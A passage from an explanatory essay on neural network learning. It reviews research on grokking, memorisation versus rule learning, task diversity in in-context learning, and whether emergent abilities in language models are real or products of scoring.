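Song and Ye tested an explanation of this kind in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. They trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 1 divided by 2 is 57, because twice 57 is 114, which is one hour past a full turn. A clock with a prime number of hours, p, has p × (p − 1) division problems, since division by 0 is undefined. Song and Ye trained each network on a random half of these problems and tested it on the rest.

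For p = 113, half of the table is 6,328 problems. Song and Ye count each answer as a choice among 115 tokens, namely the 113 numbers, the division sign and the equals sign:

6,328 × log₂ 115 ≈ 43,300 bits

43,300 ÷ 0.785 ≈ 55,000 parameters

A network needs about 55,000 parameters, then, to store the training answers as a table.

As Song and Ye increased the size of the networks, they saw three kinds of result. The smallest networks underfitted, doing badly on both trained and new problems. Somewhat larger ones generalised immediately, solving the new problems as soon as they could solve the trained ones. Even larger networks showed grokking, getting the trained problems right first and the new ones later.

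Bugallo's second step predicts a stage at which a small network solves the trained problems by surface matching and fails on new ones. No such stage appeared at the low end of the size range. For p = 113, the smallest networks to master both halves of the table had just under 55,000 parameters, which is less capacity than memorising the table would have needed.

A network with more than 55,000 parameters could store the whole table, but networks well above that size still generalised immediately. Song and Ye argue that having room to memorise isn't enough, because memorising must also be faster than generalising. They measured memorising time by giving each network random answers with the same number of bits as the real ones and counting the epochs, or passes through the data, it took to get 99% of them right. Generalising time was the number of epochs it took to reach 99% accuracy on the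 half of the real problems left out of training.

Memorising time turned out to depend almost entirely on f, the share of a network's capacity that the data would fill:

memorising time ≈ 12.068 × e^(11.109 f) epochs

| Share of capacity filled | Parameters, for p = 113 | Fitted memorising time |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 110,000 | 3,100 epochs |
| One quarter | 221,000 | 190 epochs |
| One tenth | 552,000 | 37 epochs |

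Generalising time also falls as networks grow, but more slowly. In Song and Ye's fit, it is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −1.11. From the first row of the table to the last, the number of parameters increases fivefold, while generalising time falls by a factor of about 6 and memorising time by a factor of about 85. So the smaller networks generalise before they memorise, and the larger ones memorise first. By the same fit, the larger network still learns the rule in fewer epochs than the smaller one, even if it memorises the answers first.

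Song and Ye compared ten primes between 97 and 139. The primes ranked in almost the same order by the size at which the two times crossed as by the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Grokking typically began at about 32% fewer parameters than the crossing predicted. The two measurements were not independent, because generalising time and the delay before generalising came from the same training runs. The method also worked less well with other settings. When Song and Ye varied the learning rate, they could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in only 6 of 25 cases.

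Their definition of grokking also includes very short delays. At p = 113, networks with about 138,000 parameters mastered the trained problems before the new ones in all ten runs, but the shortest delay was two epochs. Other work on grokking describes delays of thousands of epochs.

Extended beyond the original data, the fitted laws predict that the two times never cross for primes above about 168, because the table gets longer roughly with the square of the prime. No network of any size should then consistently memorise first. Song and Ye found a few sizes that did at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. At 199 they ran 190 networks of 19 sizes, and 157 mastered the new problems no later than the trained ones. With enough different problems, even networks with plenty of room to memorise usually learned the general solution without memorising first.

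All of these new problems combined numbers that had appeared in training, so this is generalisation in the weaker sense, like the pigeons' success on untrained displays of familiar pictures.

### Why a network gives up a solution that works

The race explains which solution comes first, but not why a network that has memorised every answer goes on to learn the rule. By then its training error is close to zero. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every parameter toward zero. With weight decay, training minimises

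error + α × ½ × (sum of the squared parameters)

where α sets the strength of the pull. A network that already gets every answer right can lower its error further by becoming more confident, but this takes larger scores and usually larger parameters. Varma and colleagues call a circuit, meaning a set of parts that together compute an answer, efficient if it produces large scores from small parameters. If the circuit for the rule is more efficient than the memorised answers, the network can lower the total by strengthening the first and weakening the second.

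Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of training examples. The memorising circuit has to store each added example, while the rule circuit handles it without changing. Above some critical number of examples, the rule should therefore be more efficient than memorising. Grokking also requires the rule to be slower to learn, so that the network memorises first. When Varma and colleagues removed this difference in speed in a simplified simulation, the network learned the rule without the delay. When they made the rule less efficient than memorising, the network never switched to it.

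Varma and colleagues' best evidence comes from making networks that had learned a rule go back to memorising. They trained networks on addition modulo 113 until the networks got every problem right, then continued training on only a small part of the same problems. Nothing in the smaller set contradicted the rule, and the networks had as much capacity as before. But when the set was small enough, accuracy on the other problems fell from 100% to almost zero. This happened at the same set size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as they had predicted. Near that size, they also found a few networks that settled on a mixture of memorising and following the rule, one of which got 83% of new problems right.

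This is a difficulty for Bugallo's fourth step. On a small training set, the rule and the stored answers both leave almost no error, so in this account the penalty on large parameters determines which one the network learns, and it can favour either. Abudy and colleagues' finding that weight penalties drove networks away from an exact rule is consistent with this account. Such a penalty favours the solution with smaller parameters, which in those tasks was apparently not the exact rule.

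Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because grokking sometimes happens without it, though usually more slowly. Song and Ye also found sizes at which every run showed a delay without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias, which adds to the effect of weight decay. If so, the general idea could still hold, but they measured efficiency only in networks trained with weight decay.

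### Rare rules in mixed training data

Most of these networks had a single task. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic from the same stream of text, and many of the rules it could learn seldom come up. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that size helps with these rare rules. They start from a formula that researchers have fitted to the error of language models:

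L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. More data shrinks only the last term. If the formula still holds for unlimited data, which is uncertain, a small model has some error that no amount of data will remove.

One analysis of what small models leave unlearned uses a simple network that learns several tasks at once and has room for a fixed number of features. The network does best by keeping the features with the highest utility, which is how often a task comes up multiplied by how much the feature reduces the task's error. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and a rare one 10%, and each has one feature that reduces error by 4 and another that reduces it by 1. The utilities are 3.6 and 0.9 for the common task and 0.4 and 0.1 for the rare one. A network with room for two features learns only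 those of the common task, although it could have learned the rare task if it had trained on nothing else. With room for three, it also learns the more useful of the rare task's two features.

Training happens in small steps, so a network also has to retain what it learns about a rare task until that task appears again. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues withheld the rare task for a while and then presented many examples of it together, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it while training on the common tasks. Wider networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks produced only small updates that left most of the new learning in place, and each batch could build on the one before.

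Researchers tested how capacity affects rule learning by training language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text. They inserted three-token sequences into the text that followed an invented rule, either a comparison of two tokens or a modular addition. Each rule covered 10,000 pairs of tokens, and the models saw only half of them in training. Larger models learned the rules from much rarer examples and did better on the pairs they had not seen. On modular addition, only the larger models with the more frequent examples showed grokking.

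The researchers also measured how closely the updates from ordinary text matched the direction that would improve the comparison task, looking only at the neurons most involved in that task. On this scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. In a model with 20 million parameters, the value averaged 0.10 and varied by about the same amount from batch to batch, which they interpret as random collisions between the tasks. In a model with a billion parameters, it was almost exactly 0.

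This is the best support for Bugallo's third step among these experiments, because larger models learned rules that smaller ones missed. But unlike in Bugallo's account, a small model in this theory loses the rule because more frequent tasks overwrite it, even if the model could hold all the associations the rule contains. More frequent examples of the rule should therefore help, as should more parameters. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that adding examples could even be the more efficient remedy. They also suggest that memorising can help a model learn a rule, since a model that retains examples for longer can combine what it learns from them. They don't regard interference as a complete account of why size helps, and they did not test the largest language models.

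Two other experiments mixed a rule with material that a network could only memorise. When Barron and White trained their networks on arithmetic and capital cities together, none solved the held-out sums, not even the small network that had solved them all before. That network now got fewer than 40% of the single-digit problems right. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, combined 3,000 problems in addition modulo 113 with subtraction problems that had random answers. A network trained on this mixture had to be about 1,570 times larger than one trained on addition alone to do well on new additions.

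Using 6,000 random answers instead of 3,000 made little difference. If the smaller networks had simply run out of storage, doubling the number should have mattered, so interference between the tasks looks like a better explanation. This fits with Huang, Hu and colleagues' finding that a smaller network was enough when each task had its own parameters. The figure of 1,570 comes from the best of three runs at each size. Random answers to arithmetic problems are also an extreme case, because facts in ordinary text have some structure and usually look less like the problems a rule is supposed to solve.

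### When added capacity helps and when it hurts

A network that is too small to carry out a rule can only benefit from growing. In these experiments, a network needed only about 1,500 parameters for single-digit arithmetic and about 50,000 for division modulo 113. Many rules in language are probably harder, but a lack of parameters does not explain why a model with hundreds of millions of them would fail to repeat the first item of a string.

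Beyond the minimum, the effect of size depends heavily on the number of examples. Huang, Hu and colleagues varied both, using addition modulo 113. With 2,600 training problems, accuracy on new problems first rose with network size, then fell to zero for networks with vectors of 24 to 40 numbers, and rose again for larger ones. They suggest that the smallest networks could not store all the problems, so they had to find some of the pattern to reduce their error. Mid-sized networks could store everything, and with so few examples this was more efficient than learning the rule. In their account, accuracy rose again because larger networks needed fewer examples before the rule became the more efficient solution. A network with vectors of 64 numbers learned to solve nearly all new problems from 3,000 examples, while one with vectors of 32 needed 4,000.

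With 4,000 or 5,000 training problems, the dip disappeared, and accuracy on new problems rose steadily with network size. This may explain why Barron and White's larger networks never recovered. With only 196 training problems, storing the answers may be more efficient than learning the rule for networks of every size they tested.

Added capacity is most likely to hurt rule learning when it makes memorising possible or fast and there are too few examples for the network to switch to the rule later. It can also hurt if training stops after the network has memorised the examples but before it has switched to the rule. It helps when there are too many examples to memorise, or when a rule is rare and common tasks would otherwise overwrite it. Added capacity can both help and hurt with a rare rule, because a larger model retains the examples for longer but can also memorise a small number of them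 without learning the rule.

Large language models meet both favourable conditions overall, since their training text far exceeds their capacity and mixes many tasks. But the same model can fail to meet them for a particular rule. If a rule appears in the training text with only a dozen different items, a table of those items takes up very little capacity, and a larger model should be able to store it sooner.

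## How varied training examples favour rules

Li and Webb trained networks from scratch on only ABA and ABB strings to find out how much variety a network needs before it learns a rule instead of storing examples. Each five-token prompt contains a complete example of one rule, then the first two tokens of a new string. After "ga ti ga li na" the right answer is "li", and after "ga ti ti li na" it is "na". Each prompt uses four different tokens picked at random, and the two rules appear equally often, so no single token predicts the answer.

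### The flip rate

A network that answers new prompts correctly may still be using a shortcut, so Li and Webb also intervened on its internal activity. They averaged the activity at the third token, where the two rules first differ, over 1,000 ABA prompts and separately over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. Subtracting one average from the other largely cancels the effects of the tokens themselves, so the difference should represent the role, A or B.

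They then gave the network a new ABA prompt and, at the third token in every layer, subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average. The tokens in the prompt stayed the same. If the network represents the role in a form that works for any token, it should now answer as if the example had followed ABB, giving "na" instead of "li" for "ga ti ga li na". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer changes to the one the other rule would give.

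A high flip rate is good evidence that the network uses a role that does not depend on particular tokens. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the network might still follow the rule in a way that this kind of average does not capture.

| What Li and Webb varied | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
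| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 | Near 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that keep one role in training | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

The networks with few training prompts had memorised them and got new prompts wrong. The prompts came from a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and 200 training prompts contain at most 800 different tokens. Most of the test tokens were therefore as new to the network as "wo" was to the recurrent network that Marcus and colleagues trained.

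The vocabulary result is more informative, because the networks with 100 tokens did answer new prompts correctly. They could have done so without the rule, by learning separately for each example whether to answer with the fourth token or the fifth. With 50 tokens there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ways to choose A and B, so the two rules give 4,900 different examples, and each appears about 400 times in a training set of 2 million prompts. With 500 tokens there are 499,000 examples, and each appears only about four times. Li and Webb attribute the shortcut to simple statistics of the tokens but do not work out its details, so learning each example separately is only one possibility.

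The effect of adding rules is less clear than the jump from 5% to 95% suggests. The ten rules are five-token patterns such as ABCBA and AABAB, so the strings also got longer, and some patterns use a third distinct token. A network trained on ten rules therefore also saw many more different examples.

### Tokens that always play the same part

In the last row of the table, Li and Webb deliberately gave the network a shortcut. For example, "ga" and "li" might fill only the A place in training, and "ti" and "na" only the B place. The network can then answer "ga ti ga li na" without comparing the third token with the first. It only has to learn that "ga" is an A token and that an A token in third place means "answer with the fourth token". This shortcut works on every training prompt and every new prompt that keeps the same roles. Accuracy on such prompts stayed near its maximum however many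 tokens had fixed roles.

The test then swapped the roles. In "ti ga ti na li", the right answer is "na", because the third token still repeats the first. But a network that relies on the shortcut would treat "ti" as a sign of ABB and answer "li". Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens passed this test if every token had appeared in more than one role during training, and failed if each had kept a single role.

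The flip rate of 98% without fixed roles is hard to reconcile with the vocabulary experiment, in which networks with 100 tokens reached only 5%. Li and Webb's training curves for the fixed-role experiment also come from networks with 100 tokens. They used 5 million prompts in that experiment instead of 2 million, and may have measured the flip rate later in training, but they do not explain the difference in flip rates. The fall in flip rate within the fixed-role experiment is still large.

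Networks with much larger vocabularies passed the reversed test even when every token had kept one role in training. This is surprising, since the shortcut still worked perfectly in training. A likely reason is that the shortcut requires the network to learn each token's role separately, which takes longer with 10,000 tokens than with 100, whereas comparing two tokens is no harder. If so, variety can make a network learn the rule even when the shortcut fits all the training data.

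### A late switch, and a smaller network that skipped it

The networks with 50 or 100 tokens eventually stopped using their shortcut. When Li and Webb continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate rose sharply. They compare this to grokking, but these networks already got new examples right, and only the way they arrived at the answer changed. Li and Webb used no weight decay, so a penalty on large parameters cannot have caused the switch.

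Most of the experiments held network size fixed, but one compared two sizes, with 50 tokens. The standard network had 86 million parameters in 12 layers, and the small one had 530,000 in 2 layers. When accuracy first levelled off, the flip rate was 0% in the standard network and 96% in the small one. The standard network took about 6.5 times as many steps to develop the role representation as it took to solve the task. The small network learned the task more slowly, but had the role representation as soon as it could do the task.

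Bugallo's second and third steps predict the reverse, with the small network matching surface features and the large one following the rule. Li and Webb think the small network lacked the capacity for the shortcut. That may be wrong if the shortcut was a table of examples, because 4,900 yes-or-no entries would fill a tiny part of the roughly 1.9 million bits that a network of this size can hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. Perhaps the table would just have taken longer to learn than the comparison. It is too early to say, with only two network sizes and one vocabulary tested.

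### Applying the rule by rotation

Three attention heads in an early layer identify which rule the example follows, in the same way as the symbol abstraction heads in Llama. However, these networks apply the rule more simply than Llama does. Early layers store the two tokens of the unfinished string in separate parts of the activity at the final position, one for A and one for B. Later layers rotate this activity if the rule is ABA and leave it unchanged if the rule is ABB.

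In a simplified two-dimensional picture, the network's output depends only on what lies along the horizontal axis. The B token starts on that axis and the A token starts on the vertical axis. For ABB, the network can output the B token directly. For ABA, a quarter turn brings the A token onto the horizontal axis, and the network outputs it. This rotation is the same whatever the two tokens are.

Li and Webb checked this by training simple decoders on ABA prompts to detect whether the first token of the unfinished string was the right answer, then testing them on ABB prompts (and the other way round). In the first five layers, the decoders had learned the token's role, since they picked out the A token under both rules and got the answer wrong every time. From the eighth layer on, they got it right every time. The change took place over the sixth and seventh layers.

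### Networks with a different design

To find out whether the networks needed the transformer's built-in way of comparing tokens, Li and Webb replaced the query-key multiplication with a small network that had to learn to score pairs of tokens. The flip rate was still about 90% on average, though it varied more between runs. It was 100% in networks that used the same vector as query, key and value, and in networks with separate parameters for each position in the prompt.

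They then removed attention. The resulting network took in all the tokens as one long list of numbers and passed it through four layers of ordinary units. With 10,000 tokens, it reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer, and failed the reversed-role test under the same conditions as the transformer. So the variety of training examples determined what the network learned, while attention made learning faster. Nobody has yet worked out how the network without attention carries out the rule.

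This doesn't quite answer the challenge from Marcus and colleagues, who tested infants on syllables that had not occurred in training. Every token appeared many times in the network's 5 million training prompts, and the reversed-role test only put those tokens in new positions.

Variety had similar effects on a second task, in which the network read two names, each followed by a description, and had to give the description of one of them. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of 5 tokens and near 100% with larger vocabularies. But when every token kept one role, the rate fell only to 44%, so the network was less likely to learn the shortcut than in the ABA task, or the shortcut was less complete.

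These networks lacked the symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads found in Llama. Li and Webb suggest that such heads require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

### Memorising tasks or reading them from the prompt

Li and Webb's results raise the question of why a network would first learn one solution and later replace it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) propose a general answer in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

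One of the three tasks uses imaginary urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls. A training sequence is a series of draws from one urn, and the network has to predict the next ball. Task diversity is the number of urns used in training.

Two strategies work well. A network that memorises stores the mix in every training urn, uses the draws so far to work out which urn they probably come from, and predicts accordingly. A network that generalises ignores the training urns and estimates the mix from the draws alone, by adding one to the count of each colour and turning the counts into proportions. Suppose there are two colours and two training urns, one 90% red and the other 10% red. A new urn is 70% red, and the first ten draws are seven red and three blue. The memorising strategy assigns almost all the probability to the 90% urn, so it predicts red with a probability of about 0.9. The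 generalising strategy gives (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.67, which is closer to the true value of 0.7.

Memorising has a lower error than generalising on the training urns. For example, if the draws come from the 90% urn and nine of the first ten are red, memorising gives the correct 0.9, while generalising gives only 0.83. One would therefore expect training to favour memorising every time.

It doesn't, according to Wurgaft and colleagues, because networks also have a bias toward simple solutions. The memorising strategy has to include the mix in every urn, so its description gets longer as the number of urns increases, while the description of the generalising strategy stays the same length. They combine error and complexity in one formula:

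η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's average error is on the training tasks. C is the extra complexity of memorising:

C = log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

K_M and K_G are the lengths, in bits, of the two strategies written as computer programs with any data they need. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them by running the programs through ordinary compression software. They obtained α, β and γ by fitting the formula to the networks' predictions. A network's prediction is then a weighted average of what the two strategies predict, where

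weight on memorising = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

Early in training, N is small, so C dominates, η is negative and the network mostly generalises. As training continues, the advantage in error has a larger effect. The exponent 1−α makes this effect grow more slowly than N, because networks learn less from each additional step.

In an invented example, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. With fewer urns, ΔL is 0.02 and C is 4. With more urns, memorising has less of an advantage and takes a longer description, so ΔL falls to 0.015 and C rises to 6.

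| Training steps | Weight on memorising, fewer urns | Weight on memorising, more urns |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12% | 1% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 5% |
| 90,000 | 88% | 18% |
| 160,000 | 98% | 50% |

The weights are equal when η is 0, which happens at

N = (C/(γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

This gives 200² = 40,000 steps with fewer urns and 400² = 160,000 with more. The 50% increase in C and the 25% decrease in ΔL together make the switch come four times as late.

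The formula explains why a network may learn to handle new tasks from the prompt and then, with longer training, lose this ability while its training error is still falling. In the table, the network trained on fewer urns predicts new urns well at 10,000 steps but badly at 160,000. Over the same period, its predictions for the training urns improve because it memorises them.

This is a problem for Bugallo's fourth step, in which training selects the rule because the rule lowers error more. Here the network learns the general procedure because it is simpler, even though it has higher training error. The network eventually stops using the procedure because doing so lowers error.

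### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers to 80% of the combinations of task diversity and training time, and tested the formula on the rest. They repeated this for 72 set-ups, each with 11 training runs. On linear regression, where the network had to fit straight-line relationships, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. It did about as well on the urns and somewhat less well on a classification task. Leaving out any of the three numbers made the fit worse.

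In three of the classification set-ups, networks memorised small numbers of items more readily than the formula predicted, and Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the estimated length of the generalising program by five to get a good fit. With a constant learning rate, networks also tended to move only partway from generalising to memorising.

Network size enters the formula through β. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, and they fitted this behaviour with a smaller β, and so a smaller penalty for complexity. If the number of tasks stays the same, a bigger network should therefore switch from the general procedure to memorising sooner. The formula doesn't explain why width has this effect, because the researchers fitted β separately for each width.

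### Whether there is a threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, had earlier trained transformers on linear regression and found a threshold in the number of training tasks. Below it the networks behaved as if they had memorised the training tasks, and above it they generalised. They also claimed that above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. With 256 or 512 tasks, their networks kept getting closer to the general solution, but they approached the memorising one even faster. The threshold might then just be the number of tasks above which memorising takes longer than anyone trains a network.

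Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for two thresholds in the number of training tasks. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols in which the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. Each task was a table of these chances. With fewer than about 94 tasks, the network memorised them from the start. With more, it first learned to estimate the chances from the prompt, and later lost this ability. Above about 7,000 tasks, it should keep the ability however long it trains.

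The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns each of the two solutions. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning of the general solution without changing the network's design, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which task each sequence came from, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold probably reflects capacity, because a network can store and retrieve only a limited number of tables. They estimated it by extrapolating from runs with fewer tasks, so nobody has seen a network stay general permanently. In a simplified version of the memorising mechanism, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the tables lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. A larger network would presumably need more tasks before it generalised permanently.

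A much simpler model shows the same dependence on the number of tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) derived exactly how a one-layer network learns linear regression. With ten numbers per input, training on 10 tasks worsened performance on new tasks, while training on 100 improved it. Inputs with more numbers required more tasks, but they also gave the network more parameters, so this result does not separate the effect of task difficulty from that of network size.

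The number of tasks may not matter most. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the general solution to linear regression is an unfinished version of the memorising one. In their account, a network first learns the average of the training tasks, then how widely they spread in each direction, and only later the finer details that distinguish them. A network that has learned only the average and the spread has underfitted the training tasks, so it handles new tasks much as it handles old ones and therefore generalises.

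If this is right, a few well-placed tasks should be enough. Turnbull and Simon described each task by three numbers and chose four tasks spread evenly around zero, like the corners of a tetrahedron. A simple network trained on these four generalised almost perfectly and still had not memorised them after a billion samples. Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers on sets of 256 tasks that differed only in their finer statistics. The transformers memorised an ordinary random set, but they kept generalising throughout training when Turnbull and Simon removed the first statistical difference between such a set and a perfect bell curve. These results are all for linear regression, and it is not obvious what the equivalent choice of tasks would be for pictures shown to pigeons or for ordinary text.

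### What follows for behaviourism

Much of this evidence supports the behaviourists' emphasis on a learner's history. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted what networks would do from the training tasks and the length of training, without examining any parameters. Li and Webb found that changing the data mattered far more than changing the network's design. Training history can even produce what looks like a separate faculty for rules. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025), an untrained transformer could not learn a categorisation task from 32 examples in its prompt. After training on many similar tasks, the same kind of network could learn the task this way with its parameters frozen, somewhat like Harlow's monkeys, which came to solve new problems in a single trial.

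But training history alone does not determine whether a network follows a rule. Li and Webb trained a large and a small network on the same task with the same vocabulary, and when both could do it, only the small one relied on the role. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also includes a bias towards simple solutions, which is a property of the network, not of the urns. Without that bias, the formula would favour memorising from the start.

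A behaviourist also has to explain networks that behave alike for different reasons. Li and Webb's networks answered ordinary prompts correctly both before and after the late switch. A behaviourist can fairly reply that the difference would show up on reversed-role prompts, and that answering those is behaviour too. But a record of ordinary answers would not have predicted this difference, whereas the flip rate gives some indication of it in advance. Radical behaviourists could accept the flip rate as a measure of covert behaviour.

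The history that matters here is also Pavlovian, since the next ball is the same colour whatever the network predicts.

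## New abilities in language models as they grow

In the last step of the argument, Bugallo claims that a switch from surface matching to rules explains the abilities that appear in language models as they grow. This is true only if such abilities exist and models make the switch when they acquire them. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether the abilities exist, but they have tested much less often whether models make the switch at that point.

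### Arithmetic in GPT-3

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues define emergent abilities as ones that only larger models have, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Small versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got almost nothing right, and accuracy rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was usually right on three-digit sums but was right only 29.2% of the time on two-digit multiplication.

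The gap between 13 and 68 billion parameters suggests that the ability isn't tied to a particular model size. Wei and colleagues say the same, and recommend treating emergence as the result of many correlated variables. In most of the model families they surveyed, training computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so performance looks much the same plotted against either. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion, break this pattern. They used about the same amount of computation because Chinchilla trained on more text. Both did clearly better than guessing on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. In Bugallo's account, capacity is the cause, so testing the account requires comparisons in which only capacity changes.

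### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. An arithmetic answer usually counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent of one another, the probability that it gets all L tokens right is

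p^L

while the expected number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p). For a ten-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Answers completely right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Accuracy per token rises and the number of wrong tokens falls, both in equal steps. But the share of completely right answers hardly changes at first, then jumps from 11% to 60% in one step. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model in the first row has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

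Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on multiplication and addition with the GPT-3 family. When they counted roughly how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This last result matters because the argument's weakest assumption is that errors on different tokens are independent. If the errors all fell in the same few answers, a model with 80% accuracy per token could get 80% of its answers completely right, and strict scoring would not produce a jump.

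"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent appeared under two measures. These were exact matching and multiple-choice grading, which gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. The significance of this figure depends on what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two measures.

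Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They found that as small models grew, they gave the right answers more probability even while their accuracy stayed flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because it didn't account for better intermediate steps and because jumps also occur on classification tasks. Others have criticised the smooth measures. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling task, counting token errors barely separated easy questions from hard ones and did not track the number of fully correct answers very well. A smooth curve on such a measure is weak evidence that the ability grew smoothly.

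### Thresholds that survive a change of measure

Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). On MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and school maths problems in both languages, all three models did no better than guessing until their average prediction error fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved. An error of 2.2 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%. The same threshold appeared when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right option instead of accuracy.

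One smooth measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. However, it can improve just because the model becomes less confident, without the model learning any answers. On questions with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, and a model that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75.

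Du and colleagues' result fits poorly with an account based on capacity. Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same error, so longer training could substitute for extra parameters. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, while separate models with as many as 6 billion parameters, trained on no more than 500 billion tokens, stayed close to guessing. A defender of Bugallo can rightly say that size still matters because it lowers the error, but training on more text lowers it too.

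Some tasks do require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, and presents this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. The result is good evidence against the claim that all jumps come from scoring. It is less informative about published curves, because a test that mixes many difficulties could still produce a gradual rise.

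Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that repeating the same training run can give very different results. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, with some networks adding the longer numbers well and others failing. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size.

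A researcher who trains only one network of each size can see a sudden jump in scores even when the average across many networks rises gradually. Suppose that a network's chance of success is 10% at one size, 40% at the next and 80% at the third, and that successful networks score 90% and the others zero. The average scores are then 9%, 36% and 72%, but the most likely scores for a single network of each size are 0%, 0% and 90%.

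Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they used a continuous measure, the largest error on any token in the answer. This measure depends entirely on the worst token, so Schaeffer and colleagues could object to it, but their objection doesn't apply to a second experiment. In that one, Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU questions, the models again split into two groups, even when measured by the log-probability of the right answers. Much of the difference between the groups was in whether the models had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably learned the format from the same mixture, but so did the smaller model when the share of questions rose above 20%.

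As of October 2026, the suddenness of emergent abilities was still contested, at least according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but the positions are closer than that suggests. Strict scoring probably explains many of the published jumps. However, some tasks need a minimum number of layers, and individual training runs can produce models that are clearly able or clearly unable to do a task. The claim that an ability appears at a fixed number of parameters has held up worst.

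### What a switch to rules predicts

Smooth or sudden gains in accuracy don't show whether a model has switched from surface matching to rules. In addition, for example, accuracy per digit could rise smoothly because the model memorises more sums or because it gets better at carrying. A sudden jump could come from learning an answer format.

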